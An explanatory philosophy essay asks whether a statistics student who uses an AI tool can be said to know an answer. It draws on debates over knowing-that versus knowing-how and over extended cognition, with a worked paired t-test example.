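# Knowing That, Knowing How and Extended Cognition: Can a Student with an AI Tool Be the Knower?

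## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so (that water boils at 100 °C at sea level) from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. In a separate debate, they ask whether a notebook, a phone or a computer program can be part of a person's thinking or only an aid to it. Both debates bear on a situation now common in universities, where a student uses an AI tool and hands in a correct answer, but it is unclear whether she, or anyone, knew it.

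### A student, a data set and a tool

Suppose an instructor gives a student in an introductory statistics course two blood-pressure readings for each of 20 patients, one from before and one from after a month on a new drug. In task (a), the student must say which statistical test suits the data and why. In task (b), she must carry out the analysis and defend it when the instructor asks questions.

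The right answer to (a) is a paired t-test, because both readings come from the same person. Someone whose pressure always runs high is high both times, and subtracting one reading from the other removes that. The test uses the 20 differences, one per patient, to check whether their average is further from zero than chance would readily produce. A two-sample t-test, an easy mistake for a beginner, treats the 40 readings as if they came from 40 unrelated people.

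The choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose the average pressure falls by 6 points, the differences have a standard deviation of 12, and the readings at each visit have a standard deviation of 18. The paired test gives t = 6 / (12/√20) ≈ 2.24 and a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average change were zero. The two-sample test gives t = 6 / (18 × √(2/20)) ≈ 1.05 and a p-value of about 0.30. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the paired test detects a change.

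Task (b) requires more than arithmetic. She has to check how the differences are distributed, because with only 20 patients one extreme value can distort a t-test. Then she has to run the test and explain what conclusions the result supports. The instructor may ask what she would do if two patients had missed the second visit, or whether the pressure might have fallen without the drug, since every patient took it. Real courses set similar work. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon course in which students build and justify a regression model, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others.

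Task (a) mainly concerns knowledge of facts, or knowledge-that, and task (b) mainly concerns know-how. The division is rough, because choosing a test is also an action, a good defence draws on facts, and philosophers dispute whether know-how is itself a kind of knowledge-that.

The student might use her AI tool in three ways. She might copy, pasting in the data and the question, reading the answer, believing it and handing it in. She might instead work back and forth with the tool, asking why it used the paired test, plotting the differences herself, and making it redo the calculation when she notices that it has entered one patient twice. Or she might have relied on it for years, keeping her notes in it and asking it every question about tests since she first studied statistics. She now turns to it as other students turn to memory, immediately and without checking what it says, and without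 it she would feel that she had forgotten something.

### Knowledge and luck

On the textbook account of knowledge-that, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates each condition. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. Believing something, in this sense, means having settled the question, which is more than thinking it likely. Someone who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

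Justification in this sense does not require the student to have defended her belief, or even to be able to. Most people know that five plus five is ten but could not prove it. So a student could know that the paired test suits her data without being able to explain why, and the "and why" in task (a) requires a further piece of knowledge.

The three parts are not enough for knowledge. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right gets a true belief about the time and has good reason to trust the clock, but does not know the time. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper made cases like this famous, and nearly all epistemologists now accept that they refute the textbook account. Suppose, similarly, that the tool tells the statistics student to use a paired test *because the sample is smaller than 30*. The advice is correct, but the reason is wrong,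 since small samples can call for either test. If she accepts the advice for that reason, and the tool has usually been right before, she has a justified true belief that rests on a falsehood.

Philosophers have kept finding new counterexamples to proposed fourth conditions, and no full definition is widely accepted. But most agree that knowledge requires at least a true belief that is not true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds this view in writers from Russell in 1912 to Marshall Swain in 1981.

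Some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. A person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have the book, but she still comes to know what she reads there. Similarly, a student may be lucky to own a good AI tool without its answers being correct by luck. Luck is a problem when the belief could easily have been false. Ernest Sosa's popular safety condition, proposed in 1999, requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. "Nearby" is vague, and this causes trouble. In a well-known case, Henry drives through a county full of barn facades and happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is fine and his belief is true, but most people who hear the story deny that he knows that it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Sosa accepts that Henry does know. A student who picks the one reliable statistics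 app from a store full of bad imitations is in much the same position.

Two complications matter for classrooms. The first is that people sometimes use "know" in a weaker sense, which requires only true belief. To find out how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems enough to count those who answer "Vienna", however they came by the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real second sense of the word or loose talk. The second complication is a case Colin Radford described in 1966. Albert takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and gets most answers right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, because he once learned it and has not forgotten it. Others reply that Albert does believe it tacitly, or that such a hesitant answer isn't knowledge. Whoever is right, a correct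 answer on paper doesn't establish what state of mind produced it.

### Ability

Know-how seems to have more to do with what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The fragility of glass is not an ability, because glass is not an agent. Being able to speak French is an ability, because speaking is an action. Understanding French is also a power of an agent, but it is not an ability, because understanding is not typically something one does.

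Two distinctions between kinds of ability matter for the statistics student. The first is between *general* and *specific* abilities. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve here and now. The second is between *narrow* abilities, which a person has through her internal make-up alone, and *wide* ones, which she has through her make-up and her surroundings together. Two physically identical people share all their narrow abilities but may differ in their wide ones. When the student's laptop is closed, she could be described as like the tennis player without a racquet, still able to do the analysis in the general sense but lacking her equipment. She could also be described as having had a wide ability all along and having now lost part of what made it up. Which description fits may well depend on which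 of the three ways she used the tool.

An *intentional* ability also requires some control over the result, though philosophers dispute how much. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six only in a thin sense of "able". A student who presses a button and receives a finished analysis has caused an analysis to exist, but it is less clear whether she has carried one out.

### What the tool does

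The tool in the example is a large language model, or a program built around one. Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. To answer a question, it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Its developers first trained it by running it on enormous collections of writing and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. They then trained it further by rewarding answers that people found helpful or that a program could check as correct. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and many can run code or search the web.

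Unless the model does such a search, it does not look up the paired t-test. It generates the answer from patterns that training left in its numbers. This can work very well, but it can also produce fluent text with little substance. In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, Kästner (2026) recalls trying an early model, GPT-3, on reading quizzes around 2021. Its answers satisfied the marking rubric although it had never seen the paper that the quiz was about.

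Picking the next piece usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. This matters for the problem of luck, because a student who copies sees only one of the answers she might have got. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) drew ten answers from each of several models to every assignment question in two courses. The models could generally solve the Python programming questions. In game theory, accuracy was near the maximum on easy questions. On medium and hard ones, earlier models did worse and newer models did steadily better. In statistics, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 onwards in which models often did about as well as average students on standard questions but could make mistakes in choosing a statistical model for the data and interpreting results, which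 is where tasks (a) and (b) are hardest. Those studies are already old for this technology. How easily a tool could have given a wrong answer depends on the question and on the year.

Much of the newer software needs very little from the student. An AI agent, as *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) defines it, is a program that wraps a language model in a loop in which it can use tools. The model proposes a step, such as opening the data file, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step, until there is a finished report. ("Agent" is a software term here. Whether such a program is an agent in the sense that the definition of ability needs is a separate and contested matter.)

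Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, finds that language models can complete most assignments in an introductory AI course, and Kästner reports that agents could do every assignment in an upper-level machine learning course. A committee at MIT (2026) concludes that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and essays. According to CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), faculty at California's community colleges report agents that log in to the course website with a student's credentials and complete quizzes and discussions. Most of this evidence is teachers' experience of their own courses, and none of it measures how many students work this way, but it does establish that a correct submission can now be produced with almost no human involvement.

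### From a performance to a person

The instructor sets the tasks to learn about the student, not about the 20 patients. Every examination rests on an inference from what someone did on one occasion to what that person knows or can do. Assessment specialists use the term "construct" for the knowledge or ability that an assessment is meant to measure. For task (a), the construct might be knowledge of which tests suit which data, and for task (b), skill in analysing data.

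The idea goes back to *Construct Validity* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which quotes the American Psychological Association's test standards from the year before. According to the standards, a tester who has no direct measure of a quality is interested in the quality underlying the test, and not in the test behaviour or the score for its own sake. The standards allow an exception when the test is a sample of real work, because the behaviour may then be "an end in itself". A hospital that needs a sound analysis may not care how it was produced.

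*Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the main American professional bodies' shared definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. A test's validity therefore depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. The same take-home assignment could support the conclusion that a student can analyse data with an AI tool, but not that the student understands why the paired test is right.

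For a long time few people had to choose between those readings. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) argue that assessment has always tacitly assumed that the quality of written work reflects the writer's ability, and that this assumption has now collapsed. They had a language model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions, which reduced the variance in the essays' cohesion by 70 to 78 per cent. An examiner who used to tell students apart by the cohesion of their prose would have much less to go on. Because the model rewrote finished essays without the students' involvement, the figure applies to something close to the copying case and tells us little about a student who argues with the tool and corrects it.

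### Three separate questions

Suppose the student hands in the paired t-test with a sound reason and a competent analysis, having used the tool in one of the three ways. Asking only whether she cheated, or whether she "really" knows, conflates three questions that can have different answers.

Does anyone here know that the paired test is right, or know how to carry out the analysis? The answer is correct, and not by accident, but an output can be correct and reliable without involving a knower. A working thermometer, for example, reliably shows the temperature, and few people would say that it knows how warm the room is.

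If there is a knower, the student is the obvious candidate, but it could also be the tool or the pair. Inoshita and colleagues treat the writer and the AI as one "Augmented Cognitive Unit", whose output depends on the human, the AI and how they interact. They introduce it as a framework for studying essays, and calling the pair a unit does not by itself show that the unit knows anything. After years of reliance, the tool may also have become part of the student's own mind, as the extended mind thesis would allow. The student and the tool would then not be rival candidates.

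*Validity and authenticity* (Kusumastuti, 2026) reports a seminar in which Jason Lodge of the University of Queensland asked what universities should teach and assess once AI is part of the environment in which students and professionals think. To answer that, and to decide what to mark, instructors must decide what the work is for, which no theory of knowledge can tell them. An instructor could be convinced that the student knows the answer and still withhold the mark, because the course is meant to train people to manage without the tool. Another could doubt that anyone involved knows anything and still give full marks, because the assignment was to produce an analysis that a hospital could use.

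## Knowing that and knowing how

Task (b) tests whether the student knows how to analyse data. It seems possible to memorise every sentence about t-tests in a textbook and still analyse 20 patients' blood pressures badly. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether this is possible and, if so, what such a student lacks.

### Ryle's case

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked a doctrine that he thought prevailed among his colleagues. Its defenders, whom he called intellectualists, held that people exercise intelligence only in considering propositions (claims that can be true or false), and that a practical act is intelligent only if such thinking accompanies and steers it. Ryle held instead that to act intelligently is to do one thing in a certain manner, just as a dancer can be graceful without making extra movements and a room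 can be tidy without containing an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

Suppose a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them on demand, and goes on playing badly. An intellectualist might reply that the opponent has only learned the words, and that he would play well if he seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answered that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if he happens to, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it. Learning a further truth about when to apply the maxim wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that truth too.

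Ryle borrowed another case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher points out that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it, and the teacher can go on adding such statements forever. In Ryle's words, the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason." One reply is that a pupil who accepts "if p then q" and "p" but will not infer q has not understood the word "if". That reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning, on which understanding "if" includes being disposed to make such inferences.

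A person can also have know-how without knowing the relevant facts. Ryle thought a girl might cook well without ever having considered a general truth about what happens when one heats eggs. He also argued that knowing a fact itself takes know-how. Suppose a man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it in a list. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed, a village along the road, is from Henley, but he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he has it as a museum has an exhibit and cannot use it as a workshop uses a tool.

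A student who copies "paired t-test" from her AI tool may be in a similar position. If the instructor changes the example to 20 patients on the drug and 20 different patients on a placebo, the student cannot say whether the advice still holds. By Ryle's standard, she did not properly know the answer to task (a) either. On the less strict textbook account of knowledge, she can know a fact even if she can do little with it.

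Ryle also held that teachers can tell pupils truths but have to train them in methods, through exercises and criticism. He distinguished training from drill, which gives a circus seal or a marching recruit a blind habit. A recruit trained to read maps learns to judge his own performance and to spot and correct his mistakes. Of the three ways of using the tool, working back and forth with it comes closest to such training, because in that case the student notices that the tool has entered a patient twice.

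### The regress

Ryle's main argument is that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. People can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, as they can do anything else. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin, just as nobody could borrow money if nobody had any. Ryle called the doctrine the "intellectualist legend", and he repeated the argument against it in a book, *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

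1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Whenever a person does something, she employs her knowledge of how to do it.
3. To employ her knowledge of a proposition, she must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose the student works out an average. By premise 2, she employs her knowledge of how to do that. By premise 1, this is knowledge of some proposition, and by premise 3, she has to contemplate it. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must employ her knowledge of how to contemplate, which is knowledge of another proposition that she must contemplate too. This repeats without end, so she never starts adding the numbers. Since people do work out averages, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects premise 1.

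An intellectualist can reject either of the other premises. Premise 2 is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. Someone could insist that she contemplates it intentionally but unconsciously, though it is hard to see why that should happen every time.

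Premise 3 looks weaker still, because knowledge of a fact can guide what someone does without her stopping to think about it. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes automatically, using her knowledge that this opens the door without first reciting it to herself. An experienced statistician may likewise subtract each patient's second reading from the first without thinking about the fact that both belong to the same person, although she would mention it at once if asked.

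Defenders of Ryle have repaired his argument by suggesting that using a piece of knowledge, even without contemplating it, always requires knowing how to use it. Jason Stanley replies that if using knowledge of facts requires know-how, then using know-how should require it too, so Ryle's own view faces a regress. Brian Weatherson's more recent version of the argument starts from performances that are intelligent but unintentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. If bringing the right fact to mind is an intelligent performance, and every intelligent performance is guided by know-how, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that such a performance is merely evidence of know-how, as the rings of a tree are evidence of its age. That answer seems too weak here, because what the driver learned does appear to guide her.

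The regress refutes the view that an act of thinking has to come before every intelligent act. Some scholars believe that Ryle wanted to show no more than that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that participants in the recent debate have misappropriated Ryle and ignored most of the arguments in his 1949 book. But the regress does not refute the intellectualist view that know-how is standing knowledge of facts, which a person can use without consulting it. The chess player, who has been given the facts and still can't play, is a harder problem for that view.

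### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

Anti-intellectualism was the usual view for half a century. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that know-how is simply a species of knowledge-that. Their analysis, with φ standing for any action, is this:

*S knows how to φ if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to φ, and S thinks of w under a practical mode of presentation.*

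A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees himself in a shop mirror may think "his coat is torn" without thinking "my coat is torn", although both thoughts are about the same coat. The analysis requires the person to think of the way of acting under a practical mode of presentation, and much of the later dispute is about what that means.

Much of the support for the analysis comes from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" and "Mary knows what to do in an emergency". In each, "knows" comes before a question. On the standard theory in linguistics, such a sentence is true when the person knows a proposition that answers the question. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows that she can find one at a particular shop. Similarly, she knows how to make pasta if she knows that she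 could make it by a particular method, and one method is enough. The question also has to be about herself. She might know how *one* performs a ski stunt without knowing how to perform it *herself*, and the dispute is only about the second kind of knowledge.

Evidence from other languages weakens the argument. French and Italian speakers can say the equivalent of "Marie knows to swim", with no question word. Russian has a verb for know-how, *umetj*, that never takes a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for "know" and a question word, but does not know how, using *umetj*. Intellectualists reply that the first half is about how one plays and the second is about how John himself could play. They may be right, but English grammar is still rather weak evidence about a state of mind.

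Psychological evidence comes from the patient known as HM, who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery for epilepsy. Over 10 trials, he still got better at tracing the outline of a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. His skill improved while his knowledge of facts about the task apparently stayed the same. But someone had to tell him what the task was at the start of each trial, and he could not do it intentionally until then. The case suggests that such a skill involves more than knowing facts, but it doesn't show that he could have done the task without knowing any.

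The analysis also has to deal with the chess player's problem, known in the literature as the sufficiency problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he may still not know how to swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives a sporting example in which someone knows a way to score, by kicking the ball in a certain manner, without knowing how to score. Stanley and Williamson answer that these people do not think of the relevant way *practically*.

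John Koethe and others complain that practical modes of presentation presuppose the know-how they were supposed to explain. If "thinking of swimming practically" only means thinking of it as someone who can swim does, then the ability explains the know-how and the proposition adds nothing. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that no appeal to such modes adequately solves the problem. Stanley later tried to do without them by reading "could" more strictly. The beginner knows how he could swim *after training*, but needs to know how he could swim *in his present physical state*. Glick's case of Mary challenges this. Mary, a good swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body has not changed. When someone shows her a recording from the day before and tells her, truly, that this is how she can swim right now, she believes it but would still drown.

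Carlotta Pavese gives the clearest account of what a practical way of thinking could be. She compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations a given machine can carry out. A person thinks of an analysis practically when they represent it through instructions they can carry out. For the paired t-test in the earlier example, one instruction is to divide the standard deviation of the differences, 12, by the square root of 20, which gives about 2.68. Another is to divide the average difference, 6, by that result, which gives 2.24. Anyone with a calculator can do both, but a beginner would need "Check whether one extreme value is distorting the result" broken down into smaller operations.

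This removes much of the mystery. It also explicitly makes ability part of the analysis, because on Pavese's account anyone who represents a task practically is able to perform it. She and Ryle would then agree that the chess player lacks an ability, but disagree about whether that ability comes with a special way of knowing facts or can exist without any such knowledge.

### Is ability necessary, and is it enough?

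If know-how were simply ability, nobody could have one without the other. A pianist who loses her arms seems to be a counterexample, because she can no longer play, but most people would hesitate to say that she has forgotten how. Some philosophers, including Noë in *Against intellectualism*, reply that she keeps a general ability and has lost only the opportunity to exercise it, like a tennis player without a racquet. This reply is more convincing for a pianist with her hands in plaster, because it is odd to say that someone with no arms has a general ability to play the piano. Katherine Hawley may do better by suggesting that a person knows how to do something only if she would succeed if she tried under normal conditions, which for playing the piano presumably include having arms.

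The proposal does not help with someone who could never do the thing. In their edited collection *Knowing How*, Bengson and Moffett (2011) describe Pat, who has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them himself. Some of his students have won medals and competed in the Olympics. In a survey that Bengson and Moffett ran with Jennifer Wright, the vast majority of respondents judged that such an instructor knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them.

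An anti-intellectualist can answer that Pat knows how *one* does the stunts and how to *teach* them. Ryle had already said that a good teacher may perform stupidly, and that giving advice takes further skills, such as putting things into words. Bengson and Moffett compare Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of skiing. Both know how one does the stunts, and neither can do them, yet Pat seems to grasp them in a way that Albert does not. This extra grasp may itself be knowledge of how to do the stunts, or it may be something slightly less that Pat gained from years of watching and correcting skiers. The survey can't settle which, because a respondent may have had the "how one does it" reading in mind.

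Pat's case is awkward for some intellectualists too. If thinking of a stunt in a practical way requires being able to do it, as Pavese holds, then Pat does not know how to do the stunt. If it doesn't require that ability, intellectualists have to find some other difference between Pat and the beginner at the poolside.

Bengson and Moffett's mathematical example is closer to statistics. Louis knows a procedure for finding any digit of π and knows how to apply it, but no human could live long enough to reach digit 10^46. Bengson and Moffett conclude that Louis knows how to find that digit but is unable to. Similarly, a student who understands the paired t-test could know how to run it on data from a billion patients but be unable to finish the calculation by hand. But Louis can perform every kind of step in the procedure and lacks only time, so the example is a weaker objection to a view like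 Pavese's than to the simpler claim that know-how requires being able to finish.

Hawley gives a clearer example of ability without know-how. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. Susie succeeds every time, but she does not know how to annoy Joe. In a similar case from Bengson and Moffett, Irina is mistaken about how to perform a salchow, a figure skating jump, and a neurological abnormality makes her body do something other than what she thinks it is doing. The two errors cancel out, so she lands a salchow whenever she tries one. Reliable success is therefore not enough for know-how. A natural remedy is to require that the person be able to do the thing *intentionally*, and many philosophers accept that know-how and intentional ability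 always go together.

The kytoon is a counterexample to the claim that being able to do something is enough for knowing how to do it. Chris wants to build a kytoon, a kite filled with a gas such as helium so that it floats like a balloon. She has never built a kite, but she is good with her hands. She finds long instructions online, understands each step with modest effort, and has a kytoon after a few days. Bengson and Moffett argue that when she decided to search, she was already able to build one reliably and on purpose, since she only had to begin and each step would lead her to the next. But she did not yet know how to build one, which is why she had to look it up, and she might well have worried that she would find no usable directions. If being able to find out were enough, anyone with an internet connection and enough patience would already know how to build and fly a zeppelin.

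It seems clear that Chris didn't know how at the start, but less clear whether she was *able* to. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Paul Snowdon gives the simpler case of a man in an unfamiliar room who has not yet looked for the obvious exit. The man can get out but does not know how. Berit Brogaard, writing in Bengson and Moffett's collection, replies that "able" has two senses. In one, a person has the bodily capacities and has also learned a procedure. In the other, a person has capacities that *would* be enough given the right information, as when people say that everyone can swim but has to learn first. Only the first kind of ability amounts to know-how, and neither the man nor Chris has it yet. This preserves the link between know-how and ability, but only by putting information back into the ability.

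### What know-how rests on and what it is

Bengson and Moffett think that philosophers in this debate have conflated two questions. One is what a person has know-how *in virtue of*, which might be an ability or might be attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs. The other is what *kind of state* know-how is. Stanley and Williamson answer both in terms of propositions, and Ryle, as most people read him, answers both in terms of abilities. But the two questions can have different answers. Many philosophers of mind similarly hold that mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

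Bengson and Moffett hold that know-how rests on attitudes to propositions but is itself a grasp of a *way of doing something*, more like knowing a route than like knowing that a street runs north. To know how to do something, a person needs a correct and complete conception of the way to do it. For example, swimming motions are a way of escaping an avalanche. A swimmer from the tropics may be familiar with these motions, but if he has no idea what snow is, he does not know how to escape an avalanche.

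To explain why know-how is practical, they add that a person who knows how to do something must be in a state that *could* guide someone in doing it successfully and on purpose, even if it never guides her. Pat's understanding of the stunts meets this condition, since a more athletic skier with the same understanding could act on it. Irina's false belief doesn't meet it, because anyone who acted on it would do a different jump. Whatever Chris had in mind before she searched doesn't meet it either.

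They also believe that anti-intellectualism has a structural flaw, because the cases of Pat and Louis show that it requires too much ability for know-how, and those of Irina and Chris show that ability is not enough. These cases count against identifying know-how with bare ability, which few people now do, but they count less against David Löwenstein's view that know-how is an ability to act intelligently, guided by an understanding of the activity. Löwenstein would still have to say that Pat lacks know-how, but he can agree that Irina and Chris lack it.

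### Following instructions

After finding the website, Chris builds a kytoon on purpose. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that a person who does something intentionally knows how to do it, so it seems that she learned how somewhere along the way. If she read the instructions through and understood them, she presumably learned then. But she may have read each line only as she came to it and forgotten it straight afterwards, so that she never had a complete conception of the method. In that case, either she built the kytoon intentionally without knowing how, or the way of building one that she knew was simply to follow that website.

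The second option exposes a gap in Stanley and Williamson's analysis. Following the website is a way for Chris to build a kytoon. Once she has found the website and seen that it is sound, she knows that following it is a way to build one, and she thinks of that way practically, because she can read and use her hands. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Stanley says surprisingly little about what ways are in his later book on the subject, and the omission matters a good deal here. In Rusu's summary of the 2001 analysis, the way must be "contextually relevant". A friend who only wants a kytoon may count following a website as a relevant way, while a teacher of kite-making may not.

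The statistics student is in much the same position. Suppose that pasting the data into the tool reliably produces a correct analysis, and that she knows this. Then she knows how to *hand in* a correct analysis. It does not follow that she knows how to *carry one out*, because if the tool is an agent that does everything, she carries out nothing. Whether an ability that depends on a tool can ever be know-how is a further question. If the tool gives her a list of steps and she performs them herself, she is much more like Chris. Before she opened the tool, she did not know how to do the analysis, even though she could reliably have got it done. What she knows afterwards depends on how much of the method she took in. The instructor's question about two patients who missed the second visit is a fair test of this, provided the instructions didn't cover it.

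The student's know-how may well be partial. Ryle thought that know-how differed from knowledge of facts in this respect, since a person can half know how to do something but cannot half know that Turin is in Italy. Pavese replies that people can also know in part who came to a party, by knowing some of the names. Either way, a student might know how to run the test but not how to check or defend it, and a single verdict on whether she "knows how to analyse the data" would leave out that difference.

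Critics of intellectualism have also argued that telling passes on facts but not know-how. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, John can come to know it too. If Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John still can't swim. People do learn to do things from manuals, though. On Pavese's account, instructions are enough when the learner can already perform each step. Most people can learn to change a light bulb this way because they already know how to turn one, but nobody can get the feel of floating from a written description. Instructions can likewise teach much of a t-test. Judging whether a drug caused a fall in blood pressure is more like floating, and would take more than instructions to teach.

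Luck may affect the two kinds of knowledge differently. Yuri Cath imagines Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light fittings and looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The instructions are accurate and he understands them perfectly. But the disgruntled author filled the rest of the book with misleading instructions, and Charlie was extremely lucky to read an accurate page. His belief about the method seems too lucky to be knowledge of a fact, much like Henry's belief about the barn. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change a bulb. If so, know-how is not ordinary knowledge-that.

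Intellectualists dispute the intuition. J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd tested intuitions about luck and know-how experimentally in 2019, with mixed results. If Cath is right, a student whose unreliable tool happened to give her good advice could know how to run a paired t-test without knowing that it is the right test for her data.

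## Embodied, embedded and extended cognition

Charlie's manual and Chris's website contained information, but the thinking plainly took place in the people who read them. Some philosophers believe, however, that a tool can become part of a person's thinking if she relies on it constantly or works with it closely enough. If they are right, a student might know a fact that is stored in her AI tool.

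### Four positions

"Cognition" covers remembering, reasoning, perceiving and other ways of processing information, whether conscious or not. Four views about how cognition depends on the body and its surroundings are easy to confuse, partly because philosophers use the same examples for all of them.

*Embodied cognition* is the view that the body shapes how a person thinks or, in stronger versions, makes up part of her thinking. A blind person who is practised with a cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip, not the handle pressing on her palm. What she perceives depends on how she sweeps her arm as well as on her brain. Gesture may play a similar role in mathematical thinking. In a 2001 experiment by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, two matched groups of children memorised a list, worked on a mathematical task and then tried to recall the list. The researchers let one group gesture during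 the task and told the other not to. The children who could gesture recalled the list significantly better. Goldin-Meadow's explanation is that they did part of the task by gesturing, which left more of the brain free for remembering.

This doesn't show that the gestures were part of the children's thinking. Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, points out that he used to keep important phone numbers in his head and now keeps them in his smartphone. That may free his brain for other things, but it isn't enough to make the phone part of his mind.

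*Embedded cognition* is the view that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but takes place within the organism. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could keep a detailed picture of the room in mind and search it for something that matches his memory of the friend. It is much easier to rely on the friend being the only other living thing in the room and look for signs of life. The surroundings simplify the problem, but all the thinking takes place within the man.

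*Extended cognition* is the view that some cognitive processes consist partly of things outside the body. Wheeler describes someone doing a jigsaw who turns a piece over in her hand and tries it against a gap. On the embedded view, handling the piece makes the problem easier for her brain. On the extended view, the piece is part of her thinking while she handles it, in the same sense as her neurons are.

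According to the *extended mind thesis*, states such as beliefs can also consist partly of things outside the body. The thesis is about states rather than processes. Doing a long division is a process that ends after a few minutes, whereas believing that Paris is in France is a state that a person remains in even while asleep.

Suppose the statistics student uses her AI tool to plot the differences, notices an extreme value and looks into it. She also keeps her course notes in the tool. The four positions describe her as follows.

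| Position | The student and her tool |
|---|---|
| Embodied cognition | The way she points at the plot and moves her eyes over it shapes her reasoning, or is part of it. |
| Embedded cognition | The tool makes the problem easier, but all her thinking takes place within her body. |
| Extended cognition | While she works on the plot, some of what the tool does is part of her reasoning. |
| Extended mind thesis | A note in the tool about paired tests can be part of what she believes, even when she isn't looking at it. |

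Embodied cognition is compatible with each of the other views. Embedded and extended cognition are rival accounts of any given case. Extended cognition does not imply the extended mind thesis, although people who defend one often defend both.

All four differ from an older claim, associated with Hilary Putnam, about what determines the subject of a thought. Suppose that another planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there think "water is wet", they are thinking about that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. So the subject of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, but this implies nothing about where the thinking takes place.

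### Tetris and the parity principle

The modern debate began with Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998), which starts with three cases of a person judging whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. In the first, she has to rotate the shapes in her mind. In the second, she can also press a button that rotates them on the screen. In the third, set in the future, she has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

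Clark and Chalmers expect readers to agree that a rotation by the implant would be part of her thinking. But the button sets off the same kind of computation as the implant, and the main difference is that the computer is outside her head. Anyone who appeals to that difference assumes that thinking has to be in the head, which is the claim in dispute.

Players of the computer game Tetris, who steer falling shapes into gaps, can likewise rotate a shape on the screen or in their heads. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while doing it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to move it to where they have already decided to put it. They call this an "epistemic action", one that changes the world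 to make thinking easier.

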